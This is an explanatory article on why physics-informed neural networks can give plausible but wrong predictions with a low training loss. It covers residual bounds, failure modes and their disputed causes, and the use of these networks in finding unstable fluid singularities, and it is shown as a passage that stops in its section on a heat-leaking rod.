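# How physics-informed neural networks can give plausible but wrong predictions with false confidence

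## What a physics-informed neural network is and what its training score measures

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are neural networks that researchers train to satisfy given equations, boundary conditions and any available measurements. The network is a function that takes a place and a time and returns a value such as a temperature or a velocity. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Most neural networks get their weights by fitting many examples of correct answers. Researchers can train a PINN with few examples or none, because much of the training target comes from the equations. They have used PINNs in geophysics, engineering design, biomedical engineering and many other fields.

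Training produces a score, called the loss, that measures how closely the network satisfies the equations its makers chose. Inferring from a low loss that the prediction is right takes several steps, and a simple heat-flow problem shows where each can fail.

### Heat along a rod

Take a metal rod one metre long, insulated along its sides, with both ends in melting ice. Its temperature *u* depends on the position *x* along the rod and on the time *t*. Heat flows from hotter metal to colder, so a small piece of the rod warms when the metal on either side of it is on average hotter, and cools when that metal is colder. The heat equation puts this into symbols:

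∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes over time. The right side is the curvature of the temperature profile multiplied by κ. The curvature is negative on a hump and positive in a dip, so the temperature falls at humps and rises in dips. The coefficient κ, the thermal diffusivity, is a property of the metal that determines how fast this happens. This is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation that relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time.

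The heat equation on its own has infinitely many solutions. A rod at 0 °C throughout satisfies it for ever, and so does a rod at 50 °C. Two further pieces of information pick out a single solution: an initial condition, which gives the temperature along the whole rod at the start, and boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the ends (here, 0 °C at all times). Suppose the rod starts with one smooth hump, 100 °C in the middle and falling to zero at the ends, or u = 100 sin(πx). The solution is then

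u = 100 e^(−κπ²t) sin(πx)

The hump keeps its shape as it shrinks. If κ is 0.1 square metres per hour, the middle of the rod is at about 37 °C after an hour. Most PDEs of practical interest have no solution that can be written down like this, so people have long used numerical methods to approximate their solutions.

### The loss, term by term

A PINN for the rod takes *x* and *t* and returns an estimated temperature, which is arbitrary before training. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (De Ryck and Mishra, 2024) gives the general form of the loss. For the rod, the loss has up to four terms.

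The interior term comes from the PDE. The residual at a point is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation there, in this case ∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x² with the network's output in place of *u*. The training program computes it at a finite set of positions and times, the collocation points, then squares the values and averages them. The boundary term is the average squared temperature at the two ends, which ought to be zero. The initial term is the average squared difference between the output at the start and the hump 100 sin(πx). If there are thermometers on the rod, a data term adds the average squared mismatch with their readings. The loss is a weighted sum:

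loss = a × interior + b × boundary + c × initial + d × data

People choose the multipliers *a* to *d* by hand or with an automatic scheme. An optimiser then changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the total.

The loss has no natural unit because it adds squared temperatures to squared rates of change, and its size depends on the multipliers. Recording the same temperatures in tenths of a degree makes the loss a hundred times larger, even though the prediction is no worse. A loss of 0.00001 therefore cannot be converted into an error in degrees.

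The interior term needs derivatives of the network's output, which software computes by automatic differentiation. A network is a long chain of simple operations (multiplications, additions and a smooth curve such as the hyperbolic tangent), each with a known derivative, and the software combines those derivatives using the chain rule. Ordinary training uses this technique to find how the loss changes with each weight, and a PINN also uses it to find how the output changes with *x* and *t*. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) includes code that does this for a fluid equation in a few lines. One call gives the time derivative, another gives the space derivative, and a further call on the space derivative gives the curvature. The technique needs no grid and, apart from rounding, gives exact derivatives of the network's output, whether or not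 that output is close to the true solution.

### Soft and hard constraints, forward and inverse problems

The boundary and initial terms above are soft constraints. They penalise a violation without ruling it out, and Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, note that such penalties can settle at a low average loss while leaving violations in particular places. A hard constraint is one that the form of the network guarantees. For the rod, one can define the temperature as

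u = 100 sin(πx) + t · x(1 − x) · N(x, t)

where N is the raw network. The added part vanishes at the start and at both ends, so the initial and boundary conditions hold whatever N returns. They hold even before training begins.

In a forward problem, the equation is fully specified and the task is to solve it. In an inverse problem, something is unknown, such as κ or the starting temperature, and the task is to infer it from measurements. A PINN treats an unknown coefficient as one more adjustable number, which the optimiser tunes along with the weights.

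The best-known demonstration, in *Physics-informed neural networks* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2019), uses fluid flowing past a cylinder. From 5,000 velocity readings, about 1% of the available data, the network recovered two coefficients of the Navier–Stokes equations (the standard equations of fluid flow) to within 0.078% and 4.67%. With 1% noise in the readings, the errors were 0.17% and 5.70%. The network also reconstructed the pressure without any pressure data, though only up to an unknown constant, because the equations still hold if the same amount is added to the pressure everywhere. These results are impressive, but the readings came from a conventional simulation of the same equations, so the equations were guaranteed to have the right form and only their coefficients were unknown.

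Physics-informed neural operators are a related family of models. They learn to map a problem's specification, such as its coefficients or starting state, to its solution, so one trained model covers many problems, whereas a PINN usually has to be retrained for each. Neural operators learn mainly from solved examples, and the physics-informed versions add the physics, for instance as a penalty on the residual.

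### Origins

Researchers were training networks on PDE residuals in the 1990s. De Ryck and Mishra identify Dissanayake and Phan-Thien (1994) and Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis (1998) as the forerunners. The modern version and the name "physics-informed neural network" come from Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, who posted two preprints in 2017, one on solving equations and one on discovering them from data, and published the combined journal article in 2019.

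In the article, Raissi and colleagues wrote that no theory guaranteed that training would reach the lowest possible loss, that settings which worked very well for one equation could fail for another, and that the method should not be seen as a replacement for classical solvers. They also listed how to quantify the uncertainty of a prediction as an open question. A basic PINN returns one value at each point with no error bar, so the loss is the only number that looks like a measure of confidence. Five years later, Raissi, Perdikaris and colleagues (2024) reported in a short review, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Extensions*, that industry had taken up the method, but that low accuracy compared with high-order numerical methods was still one of its unresolved problems.

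### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether a PINN "works" often slide between four different measurements.

| Quantity | What it compares | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The output with the encoded equation and conditions, at the sampled points | Nothing extra; training reports it |
| Residual over the whole domain | The output with the encoded equation, everywhere | An estimate from many fresh points |
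| Solution error against the encoded equation | The output with the exact solution of that equation | A known solution, or an accurate independent one |
| Solution error against the real system | The output with what physically happens | Measurements |

The training loss can be zero while the residual is enormous away from the collocation points. For example, a network's output for the rod could match the hump at the start, drop to 0 °C before the earliest collocation point, and stay there. It would meet the initial and boundary conditions and satisfy the heat equation at every collocation point, but after an hour it would put the middle of the rod at 0 °C, when the exact solution is 37 °C. Something close to this happens in practice. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) studied the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at a fixed speed,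 and trained a network that returned zero over most of the domain. In the regions where the residual was large, it dipped at the collocation points and rose between them. Andersen and Matsubara exposed the failure by recomputing the loss on a much larger set of random points. This check takes little compute, but they had not seen a direct comparison of the two losses in earlier work on PINNs.

A small residual everywhere is better evidence, but it is still a statement about how well the output fits the equation, and the user wants to know how far the temperature is from the right one. De Ryck and Mishra describe the step from one to the other as a hope, which mathematics can turn into a guarantee for some equations. The guarantee has the form

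error ≤ C × (residual)^p

where C and p are positive constants that depend mostly on the PDE, and "residual" covers the boundary and initial conditions as well as the interior. If C is huge, a small residual permits a large error. Mishra and Molinaro (2020), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks*, were just as cautious: they called it not at all obvious that minimising the residual gives any control over the error, and derived bounds for cases where it does.

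The error itself cannot be computed during training, because that would require knowing the answer. Published accuracy figures come from test problems whose answer is already known. In 2017 Raissi and colleagues used a network of 3,021 weights to solve Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. They could report an error of 0.067% because an exact solution exists. In their table of runs with 100 initial and boundary points, the error was 6.6% with 2,000 collocation points, 27% with 4,000 and 0.068% with 7,000. Accuracy improved overall as they added points, but a user with a new equation and a single run could not tell whether the error was closer to 27% or 0.068%.

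Even a network that solves its encoded equation exactly can be wrong about the real system. Suppose someone enters 0.05 for the rod's diffusivity when the true value is 0.1, and training goes perfectly. The loss is zero, the residual is zero everywhere, and the output matches the exact solution of the encoded equation. But the network predicts 61 °C at the middle of the rod after an hour, when the real temperature there is 37 °C.

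### Two families of failure

Computational engineers have long distinguished errors in solving an equation from errors in choosing it. The collapsed output is the first kind of error, and the 61 °C rod is the second. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, followed Boehm and Blottner in defining verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". His example of a validation failure was a code for incompressible flow applied to a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. The code may solve its equations flawlessly, but whoever chose them for this problem made a mistake. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to machine-learned models of physical systems.

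The two families call for different evidence. Mathematics and computation can settle whether a network has solved its equation, and Roache held that this kind of checking can and should be finished without any physical experiment. Checking whether the equation describes the rod requires measurements of the rod. Roache also warned that a code's good record on test problems doesn't provide an estimate of its accuracy on a new problem, so each calculation needs its own check. This warning applies fairly strongly to PINNs, because each new problem usually requires a new training run.

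A network given the right equations can still predict wrongly if training settles on a spurious solution, which happens for reasons that researchers still dispute. A network can also solve its equations correctly but predict wrongly because of misspecification, which is any difference between the encoded equations and those that govern the real system. The encoded equations may have a wrong coefficient, as with the rod, or omit something, such as heat escaping through sides that the modeller assumed were insulated. Both problems can occur in the same network. Its error against the real system is at most the sum of two errors: its error in solving the encoded equations, and the difference between their exact solution and the real system's behaviour. Better training on the same equations reduces only the first.

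Either family can produce a silent failure, in which the solution error is large but the training diagnostics look normal. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) shows a temperature field that has a residual close to zero but differs significantly from the exact solution. For misspecification, *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks trained with deliberately altered coefficients. Their losses were as low as or lower than those of networks with the correct coefficients, but their answers were wrong by large margins.

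### What "physically plausible" means

When people call a PINN's output physically plausible, they usually mean that the field is smooth, takes the right values at the boundaries, and has the signs and general shape an expert would expect. The rod solution with the wrong diffusivity meets all these criteria. Its temperature is a smooth hump that is zero at both ends, highest in the middle, and never negative, and it falls steadily with time. Every positive value of κ gives a solution with these features, so they can't show which value is right, and the 24-degree error can't be detected from a plot of the solution alone.

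Some of these features come from how the network is built. A network built from hyperbolic tangents gives a smooth output whatever its weights are, and hard constraints fix the boundary values before training starts. Smoothness can also be a sign of error. Some equations for flow without viscosity develop shocks, which are abrupt jumps, from a smooth start, and a prediction that stays smooth after a shock forms is wrong. These checks are still useful because a negative concentration or a rod that heats itself is certainly an error, but an output that passes them may still have a small or large error.

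## The view that a small residual can be trusted if training is done properly

One view is that silent failures are a training problem. On this view, the residual is a sound measure of how well a network has solved its equation if it is small over the whole domain and the equation does not magnify small residuals into large errors. If a network with a low loss returns a wrong solution, the optimiser stopped too early or the collocation points missed something, and better methods can fix it. This view concerns only the error against the encoded equation, so a small residual does not rule out wrong coefficients or missing terms. Within that limit, the view has strong support from mathematics that does not depend on neural networks and from failures that researchers have since repaired.

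### How the residual limits the error

The argument is simplest for a linear equation. Write the equation as Lu = f, where u is the true solution, f is a known source, and L stands for the operations that the equation applies to u. For the rod, L takes the time derivative and subtracts κ times the curvature, and f is zero. "Linear" means that L applied to the difference of two functions gives the difference of the two results. Suppose that a network returns v, and that v meets the initial and boundary conditions exactly. Its residual is r = Lv − f and its error is e = u − v, so

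Le = Lu − Lv = f − (f + r) = −r

The error therefore satisfies the same equation as the solution, with the residual (up to sign) as its source. If L has an inverse, then e = −L⁻¹r, and

‖e‖ ≤ ‖L⁻¹‖ × ‖r‖

The double bars denote the size of a function, for example its largest value, and ‖L⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which the inverse can magnify a source. This factor is a property of the equation and its boundary conditions, so a user can often work it out before training.

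For the rod, the residual has units of degrees per hour and acts like a weak heater or cooler spread along the metal. A steady heater of 0.1 °C per hour along the whole rod would warm the middle by at most 0.125 °C, when heat would leave through the ends as fast as the heater supplied it. This limit is the heating rate multiplied by 1/(8κ), which is 1.25 hours. So even without knowing the exact solution, we can say that the predicted temperature is within 0.125 °C of it at every position and time if the residual never exceeds 0.1 °C per hour anywhere and the initial and boundary conditions hold exactly.

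Mishra and Molinaro extended the argument to nonlinear equations, and to the usual case in which the user has computed the residual only at N training points. For a loss built from squares, their general bound is

error ≤ C_pde × (training error) + C_pde × √C_quad × N^(−α/2)

The training error here is the square root of the loss. The second term accounts for how the residual may vary between the training points. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate α that depends on how the user places the points.

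The bound requires the equation to have exactly one solution and to be stable, which means that two functions that nearly satisfy it must be close to each other. C_pde measures how close. The solution and the network must both be smooth enough, and neither C_pde nor C_quad can be too large. C_pde can depend on the network's output, and C_quad depends on how the network's residual varies. If the residual is tiny at the training points but large between them, C_quad is very large and the bound is useless. The proof does not rely on any special property of neural networks, so the bound applies to any function, including the output of a half-trained network.

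Mishra and Molinaro tested the bound on the heat equation, where a formula gives the exact answer. Using a network of 1,761 weights and averaging over 30 random sets of training points, they found that the bound was almost a thousand times larger than the true error, but the two shrank together as the number of points increased. They then trained networks in 360 configurations, with five random starts each. The true error varied between configurations, often by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and it closely tracked the training error, so for this equation at least, a low training error was a reliable sign of a low true error. In a version with 100 space dimensions, far too many for any grid, the best network had an error of 2.6%.

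### When the equation magnifies the residual

The constant can be enormous even for an equation that looks harmless. Take

u′ = 5(u − cos t) − sin t, with u(0) = 1

where u′ is the rate of change of u. The solution is u = cos t, because the bracket is then zero and the rate of change of cos t is −sin t. Suppose that a network starts at exactly 1 and has a constant residual of 0.001. The gap d between its output and cos t then obeys d′ = 5d + 0.001, which gives

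d = 0.0002 × (exp(5t) − 1)

The network's error is about 0.002 at t = 0.5, 0.03 at t = 1 and 4.4 at t = 2, where it predicts 3.99 and the true value is −0.42. Yet its mean squared residual is one millionth, its output is smooth, and it has the correct initial value.

Changing the 5 to −5 leaves the solution as cos t, but the same residual then produces an error that never exceeds 0.0002. At t = 2, the error is 22,000 times smaller than before. In the unstable version, keeping the error below 0.01 at t = 2 requires a constant residual below about 0.0000023. Other numerical methods face the same difficulty, since small early errors grow by the same factor. Someone who trusts a small residual can therefore reply that the example is hard for any numerical method, and that the user can calculate the required residual in advance.

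That calculation is not always practical. For heat flow with an added reaction term, Mishra and Molinaro's constant is

√(T + (1 + 2K) T² exp((1 + 2K)T))

where T is the length of time and K is the steepest slope of the reaction term. With K = 5 the constant is about 810 for T = 1 and about 400,000 for T = 2. These figures are upper limits and can be very pessimistic. For plain heat flow (K = 0) the formula gives about 1,500 for T = 10, although cold ends damp out errors in a real rod. A user who relied on the formula might reject a perfectly good network. The formula does give some practical guidance, however. The boundary error enters the bound through its square root, so a small violation at the boundary can matter more than an equally small residual in the interior. This agrees with their experiments, in which networks trained with a heavy weight on the interior term did worse.

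### The failures that this view has to explain

By 2021, researchers had clear evidence that PINNs could fail on simple equations. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the convection equation, in which a sine wave travels at speed β around a ring. The solution is sin(x − βt), which a small network can easily represent. They tried a range of optimiser settings and ran each case at least ten times. The average relative error was 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40. They also tried a reaction equation, in which a quantity grows until it reaches a ceiling. With a growth coefficient of 5, the error was 98%, and the network returned values close to zero almost everywhere. When they combined reaction with diffusion, the error rose from 51% to 96% as they increased the diffusion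 coefficient from 2 to 6.

They showed that the networks were large enough for the task by training the same networks in two other ways. In the first, called curriculum regularisation, they began with a slow wave and raised β in stages, each time starting from the previous weights. The errors at β = 20, 30 and 40 fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. In the second, they split the time span into short segments and solved them in order, using the solution at the end of each segment as the initial condition for the next. This reduced the error on the reaction equation from 98% to 7%, and on the reaction-diffusion equation to 1–3%.

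In the convection equation, the error in the solution is at most a modest multiple of the residual and the errors in the initial and boundary conditions, so the convection failures count against the view that a small residual guarantees nothing. An observer moving with the wave would see the exact solution stay constant and the network's output change at a rate equal to the residual. In the version that later became standard, with β = 50 and one unit of time, the observer goes around the ring almost eight times, and any mismatch between the two ends of the domain adds to the error at each crossing. If the residual, the initial error and that mismatch were all below 0.01 everywhere, the error would stay below about 0.1. A network that returns zero where the wave has a height of 1 must therefore violate the equation or one of its conditions badly somewhere. Either its loss was not low, or the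 collocation points missed the violation.

The published losses suggest that failed networks can have either a high loss or a low one. Krishnapriyan and colleagues described their failed networks as stuck at a very high loss, which a careful user would notice. Later papers describe the same failures as having a loss near zero. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the average losses for failed runs on four standard equations: 0.013 for convection, 0.017 for the wave equation (a vibrating string), 0.20 for reaction and 0.47 for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a material separating into two phases with sharp boundaries. A network that returned zero everywhere would satisfy the reaction equation perfectly and have a loss of about 0.22 from the initial condition alone, if all terms carry equal weight. A loss of 0.20 is therefore hardly better than having learned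 nothing. The convection loss is more misleading. Returning zero everywhere would give a loss of 0.5 there, so 0.013 looks like a success unless it is compared with the 0.000005 of a solved run, which a user with a new equation does not have.

### A difficult loss surface, or too few digits

Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the shape of the loss. If the loss is the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the network's weights, training is a walk downhill. They plotted this landscape around trained networks along the two directions in which it curves most. It was smooth at β = 1, but at higher speeds it became irregular and asymmetric, and they concluded that the optimiser was stuck in a local minimum, a hollow that is not the lowest point. Giving the equation less weight in the loss smoothed the landscape but did not solve the problem, because training then penalised violations of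 the equation less.

Xu and colleagues disputed this and blamed the number of digits the computer keeps. Most machine learning uses single precision (FP32), which stores about seven significant digits, while scientific computing usually uses double precision (FP64), which stores about sixteen. The usual optimiser for PINNs, L-BFGS, stops when its latest change falls below a threshold, which is 0.0000001 in a popular software library. In single precision, the smallest relative change the computer can register is slightly larger than that. The computer then treats a useful but very small step as no change, and the program reports that training has converged.

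They offered three pieces of evidence. First, they trained on the convection equation in single precision from 2,000 different sets of random starting weights, and every run failed. Second, when they resumed a failed run in double precision for another 2,000 iterations, the loss fell slightly further and the error fell steeply, with no rise in between. Third, their plots of the loss showed one connected valley rather than separate hollows. The resumed run is the most convincing evidence, because the loss would have had to rise for the network to leave an isolated hollow. The 2,000 failures are weaker evidence, because they could also occur if the correct hollow were extremely small.

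With double precision throughout, an ordinary PINN solved all four equations. Xu and colleagues also found that successful runs passed through the stage where the others had stopped, with the loss already low and the error still large. Specialised network designs that had seemed to fix the problem failed again when precision was slightly reduced. These results support the view that better training can fix the failures. They also mean that a flat loss curve is poor evidence that training has finished, since the error may depend on a final decrease in loss that looks negligible.

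### Wrong solutions that spread through the interior

A different explanation starts from the fact that zero satisfies all four equations. Only the initial condition rules it out, and that applies at a single moment. *Regularizing PINNs against Unstable Fixed Points* (Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory, 2026) makes the general point that any fixed point, a state that never changes once reached, gives the lowest possible physics loss. This includes unstable fixed points, which a real system would leave at the slightest disturbance. In the reaction equation above, a small departure from zero grows about 150-fold in one unit of time, but a network can output zero and have no residual there.

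*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) describes how such a solution could take over. During training, the correct solution has to spread inwards from the initial and boundary points. If some interior points settle on a trivial solution before it arrives, they influence their neighbours, and the wrong solution spreads as well. The residual is then low in both the correct and the wrong regions, with a narrow band of very high residual where they meet. One can look for this band as a sign of the hypothesised failure.

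The long-time convection problem fits this description. In *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), a network trained on five units of time instead of one collapsed to zero at late times, where its residual was exactly zero. Because the boundaries are periodic, the only information that reaches those late times comes from the initial condition. Solving the problem in successive time segments removed the collapse. Krishnapriyan and colleagues had obtained large improvements in the same way, but attributed them to a loss surface that is difficult to optimize. We therefore can't tell from the success of time segments which explanation is right.

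### Overfitting to the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara argued that the main cause is overfitting, in which a network fits its training points but fits poorly between them. For example, they trained their collapsed convection network on 400 interior points, and its training loss fell while its test loss, computed on 10,000 random points, stayed large. They saw this divergence in all their tests of the classic failures. *Integral regularization PINNs for evolution equations* (2025) had earlier reported large residuals between training times and treated them as overfitting.

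To separate this explanation from the one based on precision, Andersen and Matsubara returned to the wave equation, which Xu and colleagues had solved in double precision on a grid of 101 × 101 points. They kept the double precision but cut the grid to 12 × 12, or 144 points. The network failed, though it should have succeeded if rounding were the whole problem, and its residual had sharp minima exactly at the collocation points. They then repeated the run with an added penalty on the slope of the residual, which raises the loss when the residual dips at a point and rises on either side. With this penalty, the network found the right solution on the same 144 points.

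A standard penalty on the size of the weights also fixed the convection failure, even in single precision, though it took longer and left a higher test loss. A third penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, prevented the overfitting but left a large error. Combining double precision with the slope penalty gave the best results. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the mean absolute value of a reference solution. The reference is exact for the first three equations and a high-resolution numerical solution for Allen–Cahn.

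| Equation | Single precision (Xu and colleagues) | Double precision (Xu and colleagues) | Double precision and slope penalty (Andersen and Matsubara) | Points used with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.59% | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% | 456 |
| Wave | 27% | 0.80% | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% | 4,396 |

The runs without the penalty used more than 10,000 points each. Andersen and Matsubara took the comparison figures from Xu and colleagues instead of retraining those networks. They trained their own networks for up to a million iterations, so longer training may account for part of the improvement. Even so, errors on the same four equations fell from as much as 98% to 0.04% or less with an ordinary network, which is good evidence that training is at fault.

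### A weakness in the sampled residual

*When PINNs Go Wrong* (Wang, Koohy and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, placed the fault in the loss itself. Its co-authors include Perdikaris, one of the inventors of PINNs. The paper argued that the failures are not only an optimisation difficulty, because a residual computed at a finite set of points can admit trivial or spurious solutions. Mathematically, this is certainly right. The rod solution that drops to 0 °C before the earliest collocation point has zero training loss, so no optimiser could rule it out. Experiments are needed to show how often real training ends up at such a solution.

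Their experiments concerned pseudo-time stepping, a technique from computational fluid dynamics. It adds an artificial time variable to the equation, starts from an arbitrary guess, and changes the guess in small steps until it settles. *TSONN* (2023) applied this to neural networks by training the network towards the result of each step in turn. It attributed the benefit to easier optimisation, because a single hard problem becomes a series of better-behaved ones. Wang, Koohy and colleagues found that the main benefit appears when the program also resamples, drawing new collocation points during training. The combination helps to expose and avoid spurious solutions. This makes sense because the residual determines each step. If the residual is near zero at every point and the points never change, the next target is nearly the same as the current output, and a spurious solution can survive.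 New points fall between the old ones, where the residual is large, so the target changes.

They also reported that the method depends critically on the step size, and that users cannot choose it reliably from the training loss. Their program estimates it from how strongly the residual responds to small changes in the output. The paper offers a better way to train, but it supports only a qualified version of the view in this section. The residual can guide training if the program keeps checking it at new points, but the reported loss is still a poor guide to whether the settings are right.

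### Where the explanations conflict

The propagation and overfitting explanations are compatible. A wrong solution that spreads from the interior has to meet the correct one somewhere, and the band of high residual between them adds little to the training loss if it fits between collocation points. Propagation then explains how the wrong region forms, while the loss stays low because of overfitting.

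Other explanations of the failure contradict one another. Krishnapriyan and colleagues argued that failed networks are stuck in local minima with a high loss. Xu and colleagues found a path of decreasing loss from a failed network to the correct solution, and said that optimisation had merely stopped early. Andersen and Matsubara argued that optimisation had succeeded, and that the failed network was close to the lowest loss its training points allowed. Their own figures make this doubtful for convection. The failed run had a training loss of about 0.1, but their repaired network reached 0.00000000004 with the same number of points, even with the penalty included. The residual plots show that the failed network was overfitting, but it was also far from the lowest possible loss.

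Xu and colleagues wrote that sufficient precision solves all the known failures, while Andersen and Matsubara wrote that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The two groups used very different numbers of points. A large residual can go undetected between points, and there is far more room for this with 144 points than with 10,201. Precision may well be what limits training on the denser grid, but extra digits do not help on the sparser one. The wave experiment refutes the general claim that double precision is enough, but it does not explain why single precision failed on the dense grid, where continuing the same training with more digits led to the right answer.

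Andersen and Matsubara's results on the Allen–Cahn equation show that checking the loss at fresh points can detect overfitting but miss an optimisation failure. In single precision, their network got the solution badly wrong while its training and test losses fell and stalled together. They classed this as a real optimisation problem, and double precision fixed it. Later in the double-precision run, after the network had found the solution, the test loss began to rise, a sign of overfitting. A user therefore needs the test loss to match the training loss, and both to be small enough for the equation at hand. How small depends on the constant in the bound.

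Practitioners already use remedies while the dispute continues. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) trains a separate network for each window of time and, for some problems, gradually moves the sampling from early to late times within the window. It also redraws the sampling points during training, partly to reduce overfitting to a fixed set. Each step makes sense under at least one of the explanations above, and together they guard against several causes.

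### The search for unstable singularities

The most impressive result for this view comes from pure mathematics and concerns singularities in fluid equations. A singularity is a point where a smooth flow develops an infinite gradient in a finite time. Whether this can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations is a Millennium Prize problem. Some singularities are unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting state prevents them from forming. These are very hard to find with ordinary simulations that step forward in time, because small numerical errors push the flow away from the singularity.

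Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used PINNs to look for unstable singularities in three sets of equations: a one-dimensional model called CCF, the equations for fluid moving through a porous material, and the Boussinesq equations, which, when the fluid has a boundary, closely resemble the equations for three-dimensional flow without viscosity. They rescaled space and time around the singularity so that the developing flow became a single fixed shape. They then looked for that shape together with a number, λ, that sets how fast the singularity forms. Smooth shapes appear to exist only for isolated values of λ. This setting is ideal for PINNs in one respect, because the equations themselves are the object of study and there is no physical system that they could describe inaccurately.

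The training differed greatly from that of a standard PINN. They built the known symmetries of the solution, and its decay at large distances, into the networks. They fixed the value at a chosen point, because otherwise the network would have returned zero. Their optimiser took full account of how the weights interact, which needs so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks. Theirs had at most tens of thousands of weights. For some solutions they trained a second network to correct the remaining error, which for the CCF equations reduced the residual by a further factor of 100,000. They also penalised the slope and curvature of the residual, because training on the residual alone could give a "spiky" solution that was accurate only near the training points. Andersen and Matsubara arrived at a similar remedy eight months later.

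| Equations | Solutions | Order of magnitude of the largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous media | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A residual of 10⁻¹³ is about as small as double precision allows. These figures are also stricter than an ordinary training loss, because they are the largest residuals on a dense grid rather than averages over the training points. The grid was densest in the steep regions where the residual tended to be largest.

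Wang, Bennani and colleagues made further checks besides measuring the residual of each solution. They fixed λ at values slightly above and below the one they had found, retrained from five random starts each time, and checked that the smallest achievable residual rose in both directions. They also used the resulting funnel-shaped plots to judge how many digits of λ were reliable. They then studied how small disturbances to each solution would grow. In theory, the first unstable solution should have one unstable direction, the second should have two, and so on, and they found the expected number for every unstable solution they reported. A candidate for a fourth unstable Boussinesq solution did not reach the same accuracy, and they labelled it as not validated. The strictest check is a computer-assisted proof, which uses guaranteed limits on rounding error to show that a true solution lies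 close to the numerical one. Chen and Hou had already completed such a proof for a stable singularity whose shape an earlier PINN was the first to find numerically.

The paper notes recent concern about overoptimism in the use of PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and stresses that it did not use them that way. Much of the accuracy came from mathematical knowledge of the particular solution, gained by alternating between experiments and analysis. An engineer working on a new geometry under a deadline will rarely have that knowledge.

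A follow-up study shows that a small residual can mislead even experts. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) looked for a fourth unstable solution to the porous-media equations. They trained several networks at the same value of λ from different random starts, and every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶. But the solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by up to 10⁻³ in the steepest region. Since the problem should have had a single solution at that value of λ, most of the runs must have had errors far larger than their residuals. The pattern in the residual that should have helped them find the right λ was also spurious, and it barely changed when they changed λ.

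This happened because the steep region dominated the loss. A common remedy is to put more collocation points where the residual is largest, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes this among its sampling strategies. On the CCF equations, Wang, Léger and colleagues found that adding points or weight in the steep region did not help and could make the solution worse, while reducing that region's weight about tenfold did help. They then divided the residual by the local steepness of the solution to balance the regions' contributions to the loss. After this change, separate porous-media runs agreed to about 10⁻⁸, the same order as their residuals, and the fourth solution could be confirmed. Further training reduced the residuals to between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹³.

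Any user can compare runs this way, because it requires more training but no reference solution. If the runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. All 2,000 of Xu and colleagues' single-precision runs on the convection equation failed, so a user who compared a handful of them could easily have found the same wrong answer each time.

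## The view that the training loss cannot reveal physics that was left out

A second view is that the training loss cannot reveal physics missing from the encoded equation. Better training reduces the network's error against that equation but cannot correct the equation. If the equation omits a process that matters, the loss has no term for it, so the loss can be zero however far the predictions are from the real system's behavior.

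Two rods of the same metal start at the same temperature and have ice at both ends. One is insulated along its sides, and the other leaks heat. An engineer who believes both are insulated trains a PINN for each, using no measurements and the same random starting weights. The two training runs have identical inputs, so they produce the same weights, loss and predicted temperatures. These predictions are right for the insulated rod and wrong for the leaking one. No diagnostic computed from the networks can distinguish the rods, because nothing in either computation depends on the leak.

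This argument holds completely for forward problems trained without measurements. Measurements do depend on the leak, so a training loss that includes them may reveal the omission, depending on which coefficients the engineer lets the network adjust.

### A rod that leaks heat

Suppose that the leaking rod loses heat through its sides at a rate proportional to its temperature. The temperature then obeys

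∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² − k u

where D is the diffusivity (the κ of the earlier rod) and k sets the speed of the leak. Take a rod one metre long with D = 0.01 square metres per hour and k = 0.5 per hour. Both ends stay at zero, and the rod starts with the single hump sin(πx), on a temperature scale where the initial peak is 1.

The curvature of sin(πx) is −π² sin(πx), so diffusion shrinks the hump at a rate of Dπ², or 0.099 per hour. The leak adds another 0.5 per hour. Neither process changes the hump's shape, and the solution is

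u = e^(−(Dπ² + k)t) sin(πx)

After two hours, the peak is e^(−1.197), or 0.302.

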